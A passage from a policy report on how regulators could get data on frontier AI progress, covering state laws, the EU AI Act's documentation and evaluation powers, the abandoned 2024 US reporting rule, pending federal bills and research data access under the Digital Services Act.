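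New York has opened registration for the developers its law covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. The law firm Morrison Foerster says in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of these companies. If the auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own safety framework, they will provide assurance about its conduct but few measurements of its AI progress.

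CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. This helps explain why the laws reveal so little new information. They still make it harder for companies to stop publishing what they publish now. Officials also have some freedom in how they apply the laws, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI policy in the rest of the United States and abroad.

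### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator access to much better data on inputs. A developer has to document its model's design, number of parameters and training data, along with the computation, time and energy that training took. The European Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they refuse.

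The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose risks to society as a whole. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model and report serious incidents. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 series, about 7 × 10^25 operations, is below California's threshold but well above the EU's. The AI Office could therefore ask Anthropic for the exact figure that outside researchers have been trying to estimate.

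It could not simply pass that figure on, because the Act protects trade secrets. The main thing a developer has to publish is a summary of its training data, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the Act requires little public disclosure. Epoch AI could use the documentation to correct its estimates only if the developers agreed to release it.

The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. It can demand access through an API or by other means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts, which could in principle include METR or a university group. But the Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so it probably doesn't cover a model that only a company's own staff use in California. METR's case that Anthropic had accelerated depended partly on such models.

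Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the transparency index had signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed none of it. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* reports that the Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code. The article also notes that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, although neither the code nor the Commission's guidance binds the courts.

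### The US reporting rule of 2024

In 2023, Mulani and Whittlestone suggested in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that companies voluntarily report their computation and test results to the British government before, during and after training a large model. Ideally, companies would report at least a month before training began and again a month before release. Mulani and Whittlestone argued that access to a finished model could not replace these reports, because officials would learn some things too late and others not at all.

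The United States came closer to making such reports compulsory. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Department of Commerce to collect information about the largest AI models under the Defense Production Act. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The rule would also have applied to anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 each.

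The proposed rule would have required companies to report their plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalised the rule.

If it had, officials would now have almost two years of reports on large training runs. They could have counted the models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas Epoch AI had to extrapolate to estimate that there were about 30. The public would still have relied on estimates unless the government had released totals.

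### Federal bills in late 2026

No federal law requires AI companies to report their progress or give evaluators access. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would, but as of early December 2026 none is law. Any that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill to make testing compulsory. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a computation threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy before selling them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, called the bill a great first step. But MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticises the bill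 for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before a company uses a model internally.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would require companies with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish risk reports and hire licensed auditors, whom CAISI would certify. Obernolte and Trahan later introduced the draft's rules for frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

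AI companies have also tried to shape the law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are now.

The strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, released an outline on 19 November and draft text on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with fines for violations. States could still pass stricter laws.

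Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare it with two other bills:

| Bill | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, and limit how fast capabilities or inputs grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that an advanced model would need before release |
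| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |

Under the SAFE AI Act, evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, which would fill one of the gaps MIRI found in the earlier bill. With legal authority and evaluators inside the companies, CAISI would no longer depend on voluntary cooperation and could collect the same data from each company every year.

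METR's analyses of Anthropic's scores gave an acceleration in capabilities of between 1.1 and 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. A company could comply with a limit on capability growth under one formula and break it under another, so the regulator would have to choose the formula and the tests behind it in advance.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, points out that methods do not yet exist for the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks, third-party audits and reports that allow companies to be compared. The audits promised under the White House Accord face the same problem.

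Hashim and colleagues consider delay the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If models kept gaining 14 ECI points a year, they would gain 21 in those 18 months, more than the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

### Vetted researchers and platform data

All these arrangements send data to officials or to a few chosen evaluators. The EU's Digital Services Act lets ordinary academics request unpublished company data they need to study risks to the public, such as the spread of illegal content, or to assess how well a company deals with them. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users, such as TikTok and Google Search.

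A researcher applies through an online portal to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, which is often Ireland. The application must disclose the project's funding and show that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.

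The platform then has 15 days to object, and can do so only if it does not have the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets. In either case it has to propose an alternative, and the regulator makes the final decision. If the data are sensitive, the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment.

The system opened on 29 October 2025, so even the earliest applicants could have waited until late February 2026 for a decision. The clearest early results came from a separate rule in the same Act, which gives researchers access to data that are already public. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too difficult. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Companies had resisted sharing even public data, so they would probably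 resist sharing internal records more strongly.

Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator would choose the researchers, so a company could not drop a critical one, as it can with embedded evaluators. Several teams could also study the same records and publish competing interpretations. Existing law does not go that far. A chatbot that searches the web can count as a search engine, but the existing rule concerns risks from the service offered to the public and was not designed for records of how the company develops its next model.

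Lawmakers would also have to write a narrower exception for trade secrets. A social media platform can share a lot of useful data about posts and recommendations without revealing much to competitors. But a large part of the evidence about research acceleration at an AI company is commercially sensitive, so the company could object to almost every request.

The procedure is also too slow to provide current indicators, which would still have to come from regular reports. The regulator has 16 weeks just to make its first decision, and the value of the agents that OpenAI's median researcher used each day roughly quadrupled in less time. Vetted researchers would be better suited to checking past figures, for example by testing whether a company's classifier had judged its agents' work correctly.

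### Trade secrets, security and public need

Companies have legal reasons for withholding data as well as commercial and security ones. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that publishing risk assessments could expose them to claims from people their models harm.

Compulsory reporting could even reduce what anyone knows. Mulani and Whittlestone warn that a company might avoid tests that could reveal risks if it had to report the results. They suggest assurances about how the government would use the information, perhaps with some protection from liability. A rule that specified which tests to run would also help, since a company could not skip those tests to avoid bad results.

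Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told the Senate in September that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. They want mandatory independent audits because companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest on tests run by the companies or by evaluators they select. It proposes a separate body to accredit evaluators and fund their work.

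The case for secrecy is weaker for totals, such as computation and cost, than for details of methods. IBM disclosed both totals without obvious harm, though it had less to lose than a company with one of the world's best models. Security can also allow some openness. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both described how they protect their models from theft in enough detail to earn the transparency index's point for that disclosure.

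Delay would make many figures less sensitive. Suppose a law required companies to publish the exact training compute of each model two years after its release. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer could by then match that model with about a thirty-sixth of the computation, so competitors would learn little from the old total about how to build a new model. Epoch AI could still use it to find out how much its estimates had been too high or too low.
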